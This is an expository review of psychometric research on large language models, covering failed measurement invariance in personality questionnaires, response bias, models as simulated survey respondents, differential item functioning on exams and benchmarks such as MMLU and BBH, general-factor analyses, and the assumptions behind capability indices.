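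In human answers to this inventory, the items for each trait group together, and forward- and reverse-keyed items have loadings of opposite sign. None of the language models reproduced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward- and reverse-keyed items. Sühr and colleagues then fitted a five-factor model to the answers. The comparative fit index, which should reach about 0.95, was 0.58 at best for GPT-4 and at most 0.36 for the other two language models. A human sample reached only 0.71 on a similar inventory, so these low values are weaker evidence than they look. But human answers fit well, or nearly so, once the five-factor model includes three sub-traits for each trait and a separate factor for the tendency to agree, whereas the software could not find a solution for that version with the language models' answers.

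Invariance therefore failed at the configural stage, the lowest level. Sühr and colleagues could not test metric or scalar invariance because they had no acceptable common model whose loadings or intercepts they could compare.

Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, did not detect this problem. It is high when the items on a scale rise and fall together, whatever the reason, and testers usually accept 0.7 or more. The three models' averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, so a researcher who checked only reliability would have approved the inventory.

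Studies with other questionnaires and models found similar results. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two personality questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires do not validly measure similar constructs in the models, which may not have such constructs. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (2025), none of six models reproduced the four constructs of a humour questionnaire. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that four of the Big Five traits merged into one in models' answers, with correlations of at least 0.92.

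Giving a language model personas makes it unclear who the respondent is. When GPT-4 answers as 100 invented people, its answers are predictions of how such people would respond, and a poor factor structure might mean only that those predictions are crude. The alternative is to treat each model as one respondent and study the differences between many models.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

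Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, did this with 56 models, 46 of them open-source and ten proprietary. They used 29 scales and tasks that measure personality or willingness to take risks, and had large human samples for comparison. Their model of an answer x is

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait and ε is chance. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b pushes all of a respondent's answers towards one end of the scale, whatever the items are about. A strong trait raises the answers to forward-keyed items and lowers those to reverse-keyed items, but a positive bias raises both.

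Each respondent has one average for the forward-keyed items and another for the reverse-keyed items, whose scores are left unflipped. Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias b minus the variance of the trait θ. Their correlation r is therefore negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. With enough items, bias accounts for a share (1 + r)/2 of the differences.

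On a 300-item Big Five inventory, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, depending on the trait, and from +0.61 to +0.81 among the 56 models. For neuroticism they were −0.82 and +0.68, so bias accounts for about 9 per cent of the differences between people and 84 per cent of those between models. When the five models that gave the same number for every item were excluded, the models' correlations were still between +0.55 and +0.74.

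Some models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, so the bias is not simply a tendency to agree. Meyer and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation that the bias comes from training models to please users. Misread negations do not fully explain the bias either, because the correlations hardly changed when the analysis left out reverse-keyed items containing a negation. Larger open-source models had only slightly less bias than smaller ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased. Their median bias matched that of people on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice that of people on openness and extraversion.

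The same problem appeared in tasks that ask for choices instead of self-descriptions. A respondent who likes risk should choose the riskier of two lotteries, whether it is labelled A or B. A model that tends to pick one label will look cautious or reckless depending on which lottery has that label. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. The models' alphas were 0.85 to 0.96 where nearly all the items were forward-keyed, but agreement among items fell to about zero where forward- and reverse-keyed items were balanced. The high reliabilities that some earlier studies reported for language models may therefore have come from questionnaires with items keyed mostly in one direction.

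These variance shares describe differences between models, and bias may dominate them because developers train their assistants towards much the same manner, leaving few differences in personality to measure. *Personality Without Persons?* gives this explanation some support, since differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in its Big Five scores. But Meyer and colleagues also compared each model with itself, scoring it once on only the forward-keyed items and once on only the reverse-keyed items. The gap between the two profiles was about five times as large in open-weight models as in the average human profile, and two and a half times as large in proprietary ones. Averaging thousands of people cancels many individual habits, so this comparison makes people look more consistent than they individually are. Even so, a researcher could change a model's apparent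 personality by choosing different items from the same inventory.

### A common component in 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, asked what distinguishes models from one another if human traits do not. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values, emotion and well-being, sending each item in a separate request. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score, weighting its items to separate the models as much as possible, and then looked for a pattern across the 45 scores.

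Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variance between respondents. The first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models. With 45 unrelated questionnaires and 50 respondents, it would account for less than 10 per cent. The component correlated above 0.9 with scores on questionnaires as different as those on empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

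Models that score high on the component tend to agree with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experience. They are also less likely than other models to agree with statements that would make a person look good. Plisiecki and colleagues supported this interpretation by asking the models to answer as a typical human, which lets a model describe experiences without claiming to have them. They gave the most weight to items on which the models' answers then differed less, and a model's score on this weighted set correlated at 0.86 with its score on the component.

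Three psychology interns who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items for six properties. In a joint analysis of 289 of these items, those with more inner-life content correlated more positively with the component (a standardised coefficient of 0.23), and those with more social desirability correlated more negatively (−0.41). The six properties together explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in these correlations. Response bias of the kind Meyer and colleagues measured may explain some of the rest. Plisiecki and colleagues analysed only models, so there is no human figure to compare with the 47.1 per cent.

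A difference between two models on a mindfulness questionnaire may therefore reflect how readily each generates claims of noticing bodily sensations. The developer's general policy doesn't necessarily explain the difference. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of any model on the component, at −10.3, while GPT-5.4, from the same company, scored 1.4.

### Models as substitute survey respondents

Some researchers use language models in place of survey participants. They describe a person to the model and ask it to answer as that person would. For this to work, the model's answers must have the same structure as people's, but the model does not need a personality of its own.

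Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items about their attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave 37 language models profiles of the real respondents and compared the models' answers with the human data. They scored overall similarity across distributions, correlations, reliability, factor structure, group differences and indirect effects between variables. The best model scored 0.81. A statistical method that copied the distributions and correlations of other respondents' answers, without using the wording of the items, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

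The models reproduced some of the structure found in people's answers, including the direction of the relationships between the scales. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a profile's role from employee to manager, or changed its level of education, the models' answers shifted in the same direction as in people and by a similar amount. For role, the shift was 0.49 standard deviations in the models and 0.46 in people.

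On the engagement questionnaire, the loadings for 10 of the 37 models resembled the human loadings no more than if the items had been shuffled. The models also used less of the answer scale than people did. A regression trained on the models' answers predicted people's answers worse than guessing the average would have, and the models' data contained four significant indirect effects that were absent in people. These models might have been useful to a researcher who wanted only the likely direction of an effect, but a researcher who used them to test a theory of how the variables influence each other could have published a false result.

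The models' answers were also too consistent. In a follow-up audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the average correlation between items was 0.36 for the typical language model and 0.25 for the same 100 people. Real respondents have mixed feelings about their jobs, and the models' answers show less of this. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, a 2026 study of simulated answers to scales calibrated on people, found a related problem: a model chose the lowest category too rarely. Among people who had not used the internet for a month, 78 per cent of the answers on one scale were in the lowest category. When a model played people with that history, only 17 per cent of its answers were in that category, and most of the rest were one category higher. Yet the reliability of the model's answers was within 0.02 of the human value.

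Other results suggest that models have learned much about how human traits go together. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) gave models the answers of 272 Taiwanese students on one psychological scale and asked the models to predict the students' answers on six others. The larger models reproduced the human correlations between the scales but exaggerated them, even after a correction for measurement error in the human data. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) finds that the internal representations of traits in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct match the structure psychologists have found in human judgements of personality.

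These findings are compatible with the failures of invariance. A model can accurately represent how personality traits vary together in people without its own answers varying in the same way, just as a novelist can know that anxious people tend to sleep badly without being anxious.

### Questionnaire scores and what models do

The factor structure would matter less if the scores predicted behaviour, because a developer could use a score that predicted which model will make sexist remarks, whatever it measured. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) checked whether scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality matched the behaviour of 17 models. The scores were moderately reliable when the items and prompts varied, but they did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks.

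*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an even starker figure from STONIC, a study of values. The median rank correlation was 0.04 across 14 comparisons between a model's answers to a values questionnaire and its free-text responses to situations. Writing new items for models has not removed the problem, as the title of *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) indicates.

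People's personality scores also predict particular actions only weakly, so the standard applied to models in some of this evidence may be unfair. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Big Five questions with questions about the intention to perform a specific action, using 11 models and four behavioural tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions matched behaviour about as well as they do in people, but Big Five scores did not. When they were in separate conversations, stated intentions still matched behaviour only if the behaviour depended little on the immediate prompt. Giving a model a persona made its self-reports more stable but did not make its behaviour match them.

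The result from shared conversations is hard to interpret because a model can read its earlier answer and stay consistent with it. Success was limited in separate conversations, which are a better test of whether a questionnaire can stand in for observing the model. The form of the items also matters. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes personality tests that added choices in detailed scenarios to the usual self-descriptions. The relations between traits were more coherent in these tests.

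### Exams taken by students and chatbots

Exam questions have correct answers, so the examiner does not need to trust the test-taker's description of itself. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) looked for items that were easier for students than for chatbots of equal overall ability, or the reverse. They used a high-school chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice items and 931 student respondents, and the quantitative section of a university entrance exam with 40 items and more than 4,800 respondents. Both tests included figures and formulas.

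Six chatbots took each test 20 times. They were an older and a newer version of OpenAI's GPT (4o and 5.2), Google's Gemini (1.5 Pro and 3 Pro) and Anthropic's Claude (3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet). For every item, Zeinfeld and colleagues fitted the equation

log odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG,

where R is the number of other items the test-taker got right, and G is 0 for a student and 1 for a chatbot. A β₂ other than zero indicates uniform DIF, and a β₃ other than zero indicates non-uniform DIF. The researchers flagged an item if either effect was statistically significant and the two together improved the fit by a set minimum.

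They flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry items and 10 of the 40 entrance-exam items. Four of the chemistry items favoured the chatbots and six the students, while on the entrance exam six favoured the chatbots and four the students. Two chemistry experts then reviewed the flagged chemistry items. Eight of these, with the percentage of correct answers in each group, were:

| Item | What it involves | Students | Chatbots |
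|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The particles of table salt when it dissolves | 56.3 | 86.5 |
| 16 | Concentration through a series of changes to a solution | 42.9 | 91.7 |
| 17 | Conservation of mass in a whole experiment | 48.4 | 97.9 |
| 19 | Oxidation states and the transfer of electrons | 37.4 | 80.2 |
| 6 | Simplified particle diagrams and labels for solutions | 91.8 | 47.9 |
| 7 | The same kind of diagrams and labels | 96.8 | 66.7 |
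| 14 | From gas volume to mass, through a balanced equation | 82.7 | 45.8 |
| 15 | Gas volumes measured under the same conditions | 78.3 | 36.5 |

The experts noted that several items in the first half of the table contain traps for students. For instance, many students think that table salt consists of atoms, and item 12 includes a wrong answer based on that belief. The chatbots usually avoided it. Items 6 and 7 use diagrams that leave out the water molecules, a convention that students know from class. Item 15 depends on a phrase about equal conditions, which implies that gas volumes are proportional to numbers of molecules.

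These explanations are plausible but untested. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they began, and they did not look at unflagged items for comparison. They attributed the chatbots' trouble with items 14 and 15 partly to the number of steps, but item 16 also has several steps, and the chatbots got it right in more than nine runs out of ten. The diagrams are a more plausible cause. Researchers could test this by describing the diagrams in words and giving the items to the chatbots again.

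To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times and reran the analysis. The regression method flagged nothing on the entrance exam in any run, but on the chemistry test it often flagged items 5, 9 and 10, which all had little relation to the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend excluding such items, which would remove item 5 from the ten.

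This control is imperfect because the random students were all different people, whereas the 120 chatbot papers came from six systems that may repeat the same mistakes from run to run. A group made of six students' papers, each copied 20 times, would probably also show DIF, because those six happened to know some topics better than others. The number of flagged items is therefore less certain than the significance tests imply. The largest differences in the table are harder to attribute to a few unusual test-takers, since all six chatbots must have answered item 17 correctly most of the time, while fewer than half of the students got it right.

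The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged far more items, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam, and produced more false alarms in the control runs. Its published results may also misstate which group each flagged item favours. They are the opposite of the regression results for all 20 items that both methods flagged. In chemistry, the eight items listed as favouring chatbots are exactly the eight on which chatbots did worse than students. The two groups had similar average scores, so a reversed label is a much more likely explanation than a real effect.

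Some evidence suggests that the order of item difficulty is partly the same for people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to estimate how hard exam questions are by giving them to language models. Models often preserve much of the human order, though how much varies widely by subject and test. They are worse at estimating the actual difficulty values. On a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 items, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. If the models were stronger than the students, that could explain an equal shift on every item but not changes in the order.

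### From questionnaires to tests of ability

The questionnaire studies give a strong reason to check invariance on ability tests, but they are weak evidence of what the check will find. Much of the trouble with personality inventories comes from features that exams lack. Inventories ask about things like worrying and going to parties, and it is uncertain whether a language model has anything for such items to measure. A tendency to agree with statements can also distort inventory scores, but it doesn't help a test-taker balance a chemical equation, which has the same correct answer for everyone.

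Response bias also affects exams differently from inventories. Didenko and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which LLaMA-30B, an early model, chose option A 34.6 per cent of the time and option D 15.8 per cent on questions whose correct answers were evenly spread. If the correct answers on a four-option exam are evenly spread, a model that knows half of them and chooses A for the rest will score 62.5 per cent, which is what a student who knows half and guesses the rest at random would average. But the model will get every question whose correct answer is A and only half of the others. A habit like this can be mistaken for a trait on an inventory, but on a balanced exam it leaves the total unchanged and appears as DIF that follows the position of the correct answer. An examiner can remove this DIF by rotating the options.

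Other lessons do carry over. High reliability is no evidence that a test measures the same thing in a new group, whether the items cover opinions or arithmetic. Validating a test on people also doesn't establish that it measures the same thing in models, and the exam results show that this problem occurs in practice.

The students and chatbots had similar average scores in chemistry but tended to find different items hard. Over all 22 items, the students got 71 per cent right and the chatbots 76. The chatbots led by 90 to 66 on 14 of the items and trailed by 52 to 81 on the other eight. An exam with equal numbers of both sorts would put the students ahead, by 73 to 71. Sorting the items by their results exaggerates how neatly they divide. But because students tend to find the same questions hard, a teacher who knows a student's total can make a fair guess at which questions the student got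 right. The same guess about a chatbot with that total would be wrong on items 6 and 16, and the total would poorly predict the chatbot's score on a chemistry exam with more diagrams.

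## One benchmark across many AI models

Two AI models can reach the same total on a public leaderboard in different ways, even though they have more in common than a chatbot and a student do. Most of the models are transformers that learned from similar text, and all of them answer the same questions. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, give an example from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models of 70 billion parameters, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97 and 64.85 per cent, a difference of seven answers in 5,761. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects.

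Two pupils with equal marks can also be strong in different subjects, so this difference is not by itself a failure of measurement invariance. Invariance would fail only if the difference were systematic between groups, such as between one developer's models and the rest.

### An audit of MMLU

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. The models came from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and had between 3.2 million and more than 180 billion parameters. Each had answered all 14,042 items of the MMLU test, which gave about 14 million right or wrong answers. Paquin and Jain fitted the two-parameter logistic model to these answers.

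MMLU's designers class 19 of its 57 subjects as STEM. Those subjects contain 3,153 items, and the other 38 contain 10,889. Paquin and Jain fitted a second statistical model that gave each language model two abilities, one for STEM items and one for all other items. If MMLU measured a single ability, the two would correlate perfectly. The estimated correlation was 0.965. A simpler calculation, which used equal numbers of items from each group and corrected for chance error, gave 0.977.

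Adding parameters to a model nearly always improves its fit to the data it was fitted to, so Paquin and Jain also hid 5 per cent of the answers and tried to predict them. The version with two abilities predicted them better, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the gain was tiny, like raising the average probability given to the actual outcome from 60 to 60.02 per cent across about 704,000 hidden answers.

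The two abilities therefore differ, but they share about 93 per cent of their variance. In 83.5 per cent of the language models, they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other. The clearest exceptions were models tuned for reasoning, such as Qwen2-72B, which was 0.88 standard deviations better at science than at the rest.

Paquin and Jain draw the stronger conclusion that MMLU mainly measures factual recall rather than reasoning, but their evidence is weak. They grouped the items by subject, although they acknowledge that college biology needs much recall and that formal logic, which is outside the science group, needs inference. They also scored the text of every question for nine features, such as the length of its chain of reasoning and the rarity of its words, which together explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in difficulty. Picking the 50 best models by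 total score would miss 22 per cent of the 50 best at science, but it would miss just as large a share of the 50 best on randomly chosen groups of 19 subjects.

One of the nine features did work differently in the two groups of items, even under the strictest statistical correction. Science questions with a higher proportion of names, such as those of people and places, tended to be harder, while names made no difference in other subjects. This result compares groups of items, whereas invariance concerns groups of test-takers. A school exam could mix history with mathematics and still work the same way for every pupil. Paquin and Jain acknowledge that their design does not strictly prove that a single ability is incomparable across models.

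### Items that favour one model family

Paquin and Jain also compared model families using the Mantel–Haenszel method, which matches test-takers on ability. They sorted the models into ten bands of estimated ability and used the 319 Llama models as the reference group. Testers conventionally class an item's DIF as A (negligible), B (moderate) or C (large). Class B begins at an odds ratio of about 1.5, for example when 60 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of an equally able group pass an item.

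When each model family was compared with Llama, 42.9 per cent of the items were flagged as class B or C for Mixtral, 44.9 per cent for Solar and 30.2 per cent for Yi. About a third of the test, 4,714 items, was in class A in all three comparisons. In each family, the share of flagged items was 7 to 8 percentage points higher in science than in other subjects.

For comparison, *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports significant DIF in an average of 31.8 per cent of MMLU items when models take the test in another language instead of English. The criteria differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but replacing Llama with Solar seems to change how the items function at least as much as translating them does.

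Solar and Llama models in the same ability band tend to answer somewhat different items correctly. This does not make the total score unfair to any family, because the bands are based on answers to the same items, so a family's advantages and disadvantages must roughly cancel out over the whole test. Because of the anchor problem, the method would miss an advantage on every item, such as one from training on the entire test.

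Some of the DIF may also arise because the models are related, much as with the six chatbots that each took a chemistry test 20 times. If nearly all the Solar models descend from one base model, they may share the gaps in its knowledge. A researcher could check by comparing the Llama family with the descendants of just one Llama model. If that comparison also flagged 40 per cent of the items, differences between families would explain little of the DIF.

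Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether such items affect rankings. They compared the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five benchmarks, with between 1,823 and 5,000 models on each. Some apparent DIF reflects a difference in skill, so they first fitted a statistical model with up to 128 dimensions of ability, without using information about which family each language model belonged to. They then looked for remaining differences between families.

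For each benchmark, Zheng and Yang kept the half of the items with the smallest remaining differences and weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. They chose these items using models from half of the people and organisations that had uploaded them, and scored the models from the other half. Then they swapped the halves. Overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5 to 4.2 per cent of pairs from different families switched places. But pairs whose original scores were within one percentage point of each other switched much more often:

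| Benchmark | What it asks | Pairs within one point | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder questions in the style of MMLU | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | Reasoning tasks | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of a passage | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a sentence | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

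The last column is the median for 1,000 random selections with the same length and mix of items. If the original order were unrelated to the new one, half of the pairs would reverse, and MMLU-Pro comes close to that. On WinoGrande, removing the high-DIF items made no more difference than removing items at random.

Family explains only part of the effect. Near-tied models from the same family also switched places about 10 percentage points more often than they did on random items. On the four affected benchmarks, the excess for models from different families was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. A leaderboard gap of less than one point between models from different families is therefore poor evidence that one is better. The results don't suggest that leaderboards favour a particular developer's models, because each family did better on the low-DIF items of some benchmarks and worse on those of others.

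The item differences are not just noise. When Zheng and Yang analysed the two halves separately, between 31.5 and 38.5 per cent of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. It is still unclear what these items have in common. Zheng and Yang had two language models label 250 of them, and 250 matched items with less DIF, for ten yes-or-no content features, but no feature reliably separated the two sets. The family labels came from the models' names, so a difference between families could reflect architecture, training text or the habits of the people who fine-tune those models.

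Topic labels might miss differences between models that depend on which answer is correct. Luo and colleagues added a distance term to the Rasch model, which let them place 1,348 language models and the BBH items on one map. The further an item is from a language model on the map, the lower that model's estimated chance of success. Items with the same correct answer often ended up close together. In a task about following directions, the 145 items with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. Some models evidently did better when a particular answer was correct, and this pattern was stronger when the harness scored option letters instead of the options' text.

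Luo and colleagues then estimated how much this tendency contributed to each model's score. When they removed that contribution, two models whose totals differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. They analysed individual models, so their results do not show that whole families share such tendencies. If families did share them, items with only their correct answer in common would show DIF between families.

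### The evidence for a general factor

Despite this DIF, models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance, and a comparison with random data did not support adding a second. All ten loadings were above 0.76. When scores are standardised, a loading is the correlation between a benchmark and the factor, so every benchmark was closely related to whatever they have in common.

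Earlier studies found less agreement, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Burnell and colleagues found three factors among 29 models on 34 tasks and called them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac tried to fit abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence to results from 591 AI models, but could not get an acceptable statistical model. They settled for a general factor, which accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance, and a narrower one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts to the choice of tests and models.

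The choice of tests matters because a general factor describes only the benchmarks in the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. But one version of the tests, which used pictures of abstract patterns with a missing piece, correlated at only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion, but it would be premature to assume that scores on any new test will correlate strongly with scores on existing ones.

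Finding a general factor also does little to establish invariance. Haznitrama and colleagues fitted one set of loadings to all 156 models, which does not test whether the loadings differ between families. Nor does a general factor establish that a general ability exists. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of models from two generations, all tested on ten benchmarks. Within each generation, scores on different benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, are uncorrelated, but the newer generation averages 3.5 standard deviations higher on every benchmark. In the combined sample, every pair of benchmarks will correlate at about 0.75, and one factor will account for about 75 per cent of the variance. That factor would describe the sample accurately, but it would only separate new models from old ones.

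Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but the effect does occur. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that correlations are higher for benchmarks with sparse data over wide time ranges, because models separated by years differ on almost any task.

### Ability or size

Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Language models predict text better, in a regular way, as developers increase parameters, training text and computation together. Adult intelligence testing has no equivalent, and the closest parallel is perhaps a sample of children aged five to fifteen who take the same school tests. The older children will do better at everything, so a factor analysis that ignores age will find a strong general factor that mostly reflects age.

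The problem matters for discriminant validity, which requires two mathematics benchmarks to correlate more strongly with each other than with a geography test. Kearns points out that if all benchmarks correlate about equally, there is no reason to think the mathematics benchmarks measure a specifically mathematical ability. In Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, the median correlation was 0.68 within categories and 0.79 between them, so sharing a category made little difference. The analysis also cautions that general capability is strongly correlated with training compute and release date, so the correlations depend on which models were tested on each benchmark.

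Parameter count explains only part of the variation in these factors. In the study of 29 models, the correlation between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.70, so size accounts for about half of the variance in that factor. In the study of 591 models, a curve based on parameter count explained 25 per cent of the variance in the general factor. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because a small model trained on a great deal of text may have taken more computation to train than a large one trained on little.

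Ruan and colleagues, whose method Kearns also reviews, included computation explicitly. They summarised seven benchmarks with three components and described the abilities s of a model i from family f as

sᵢ ≈ t_f · log(cᵢ) + v_f,

where cᵢ is the computation used to train the model. The vectors t and v differ between families, so one family may gain more ability than another from the same increase in computation. The expected score on a new benchmark is then an S-shaped function of β·sᵢ + α. Here β and α are the same for every family, so the method assumes invariance between families.

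Kearns combined the two approaches in a "structured capabilities model", in which an AI model's size influences its abilities, and those abilities produce its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. Ordinary factor models leave out size, and the method of Ruan and colleagues leaves out measurement error. Kearns reports that, on a large set of results from Hugging Face's leaderboard, the combined model fitted better than ordinary factor models by indices that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set better than the method based on computation. The dominant factor that had appeared to track size no longer appeared in the combined model.

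This is good evidence that analysts should include size, but it does not rule out that the general factor is an ability. Children get better at reading and arithmetic as they grow up, and that improvement is real even if a statistician removes the effect of age from their scores. Similarly, making a model larger may cause a general improvement that helps with many tasks. Anyone choosing a model would want the score to include that improvement, but a researcher studying whether mathematics and coding depend on one ability or two should remove it by comparing models of similar size.

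### Models as a statistical population

The standard methods assume that the test-takers are a sample from some larger population, but for language models it is hard to say what that population would be. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit include only 869 distinct checkpoints, or saved versions of a network, because the same one often appears under more than one name. These checkpoints cover just 50 combinations of base family and size, an average of fewer than six for each of the nine families. A comparison of two families may therefore involve hundreds of entries but very few independent designs.

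*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) shows that closely related models can make similar errors. It fits a response model to account for ability and item difficulty, then correlates the remaining errors for all 276 pairs of AI models. The two highest correlations were between two Phi models and between two Llama models. When two closely related models miss the same question, the second miss may therefore add little information.

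Paquin and Jain regard this redundancy as harmless for estimating item difficulty, though not for statistics that count models. When they split the 1,000 models randomly into halves, the difficulties estimated from each half were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.992. But each half contained relatives of models in the other. When they compared 99 early models, such as Llama 2 and Falcon, with 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, the correlation was 0.832, lower than the 0.967 expected from chance error alone. The difficulty estimates were precise for this mix of models, but some questions had become relatively easier or harder for the newer generation. Those newer models date from around 2024, and Paquin and Jain leave open whether their findings extend to closed frontier models.

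Another problem is that developers may release only the models that did well in their own tests, as Kearns notes. This selection can hide weak models and distort the correlations between abilities. Suppose a company releases a model only if its combined score in mathematics and coding is high enough. Any released model that is poor at mathematics must then be good at coding. The two skills will be less strongly correlated among the released models than among all the models the company trained, and might even be negatively correlated.

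Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of examples, creates new models to test and can also change how an item works. Luo and colleagues compared two versions of Mistral 7B that share a base model and an early stage of fine-tuning but differ in a later one. Their BBH totals differed by 17 answers, and their totals on 250 items that asked for the funniest misspelling of a name differed by only four. Yet on those 250 items, one version scored about 30 percentage points higher when the correct answer was A, and the other scored about 35 points higher when it was C. The two models would count as the same family, so invariance between families would not guarantee that an item works the same way in every member of a family.

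Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out another problem. The statistical software was designed for human testing, where there are usually many test-takers and relatively few items. AI benchmarks tend to have far more items and fewer models, and the models' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve.

Researchers can reduce some of these problems by limiting how much each group of related models counts. Zheng and Yang used at most five models from any one uploader and family to look for differential item functioning (DIF), and only one for the rankings. Their result for four of the five benchmarks held up when they changed these limits or left out any one of the five families. They could not account for unreleased models.

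### What a capability index assumes

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a well-known attempt to express a model's general capability in one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale.

The index included 39 benchmarks when Epoch AI analysed it, and a model needs scores on at least four of them to receive a value. Its scale is arbitrary and is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

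The calculation behind Epoch AI's index resembles the two-parameter logistic model, with whole benchmarks in place of items and an expected score in place of the chance of a correct answer. Epoch AI estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and steepness together from the available results. A benchmark's difficulty and steepness are the same for all models, so the index assumes no differential item functioning (DIF) between developers, generations or architectures.

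This assumption matters more here than on an ordinary leaderboard because different models have scores on different benchmarks. Suppose one developer's models perform one unit above their general capability on agentic benchmarks, where a model operates software or carries out a long task, and one unit below it on mathematics. If all benchmarks are equally informative, the capability estimate for a model with two scores of each kind will be about right. With three agentic scores and one in mathematics, the estimate will be about half a unit too high, and with the reverse, about half a unit too low.

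Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the organisation's own data, covering benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and gave positive weight to every benchmark that contributed much to it. The second gave positive weight to agentic benchmarks such as OSWorld, and negative weight to vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

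The second component was only borderline significant. Epoch AI had also filled in each model's missing scores using the models with the most similar results. If a Claude model's closest matches are other Claude models, this could have made the developers look more distinct than they are. If the component is real, one can say either that Claude models have more of a separate agentic ability or that agentic benchmarks are easier for them than for other models of equal general capability. Either way, a single capability value would underestimate their scores on some benchmarks and overestimate them on others.

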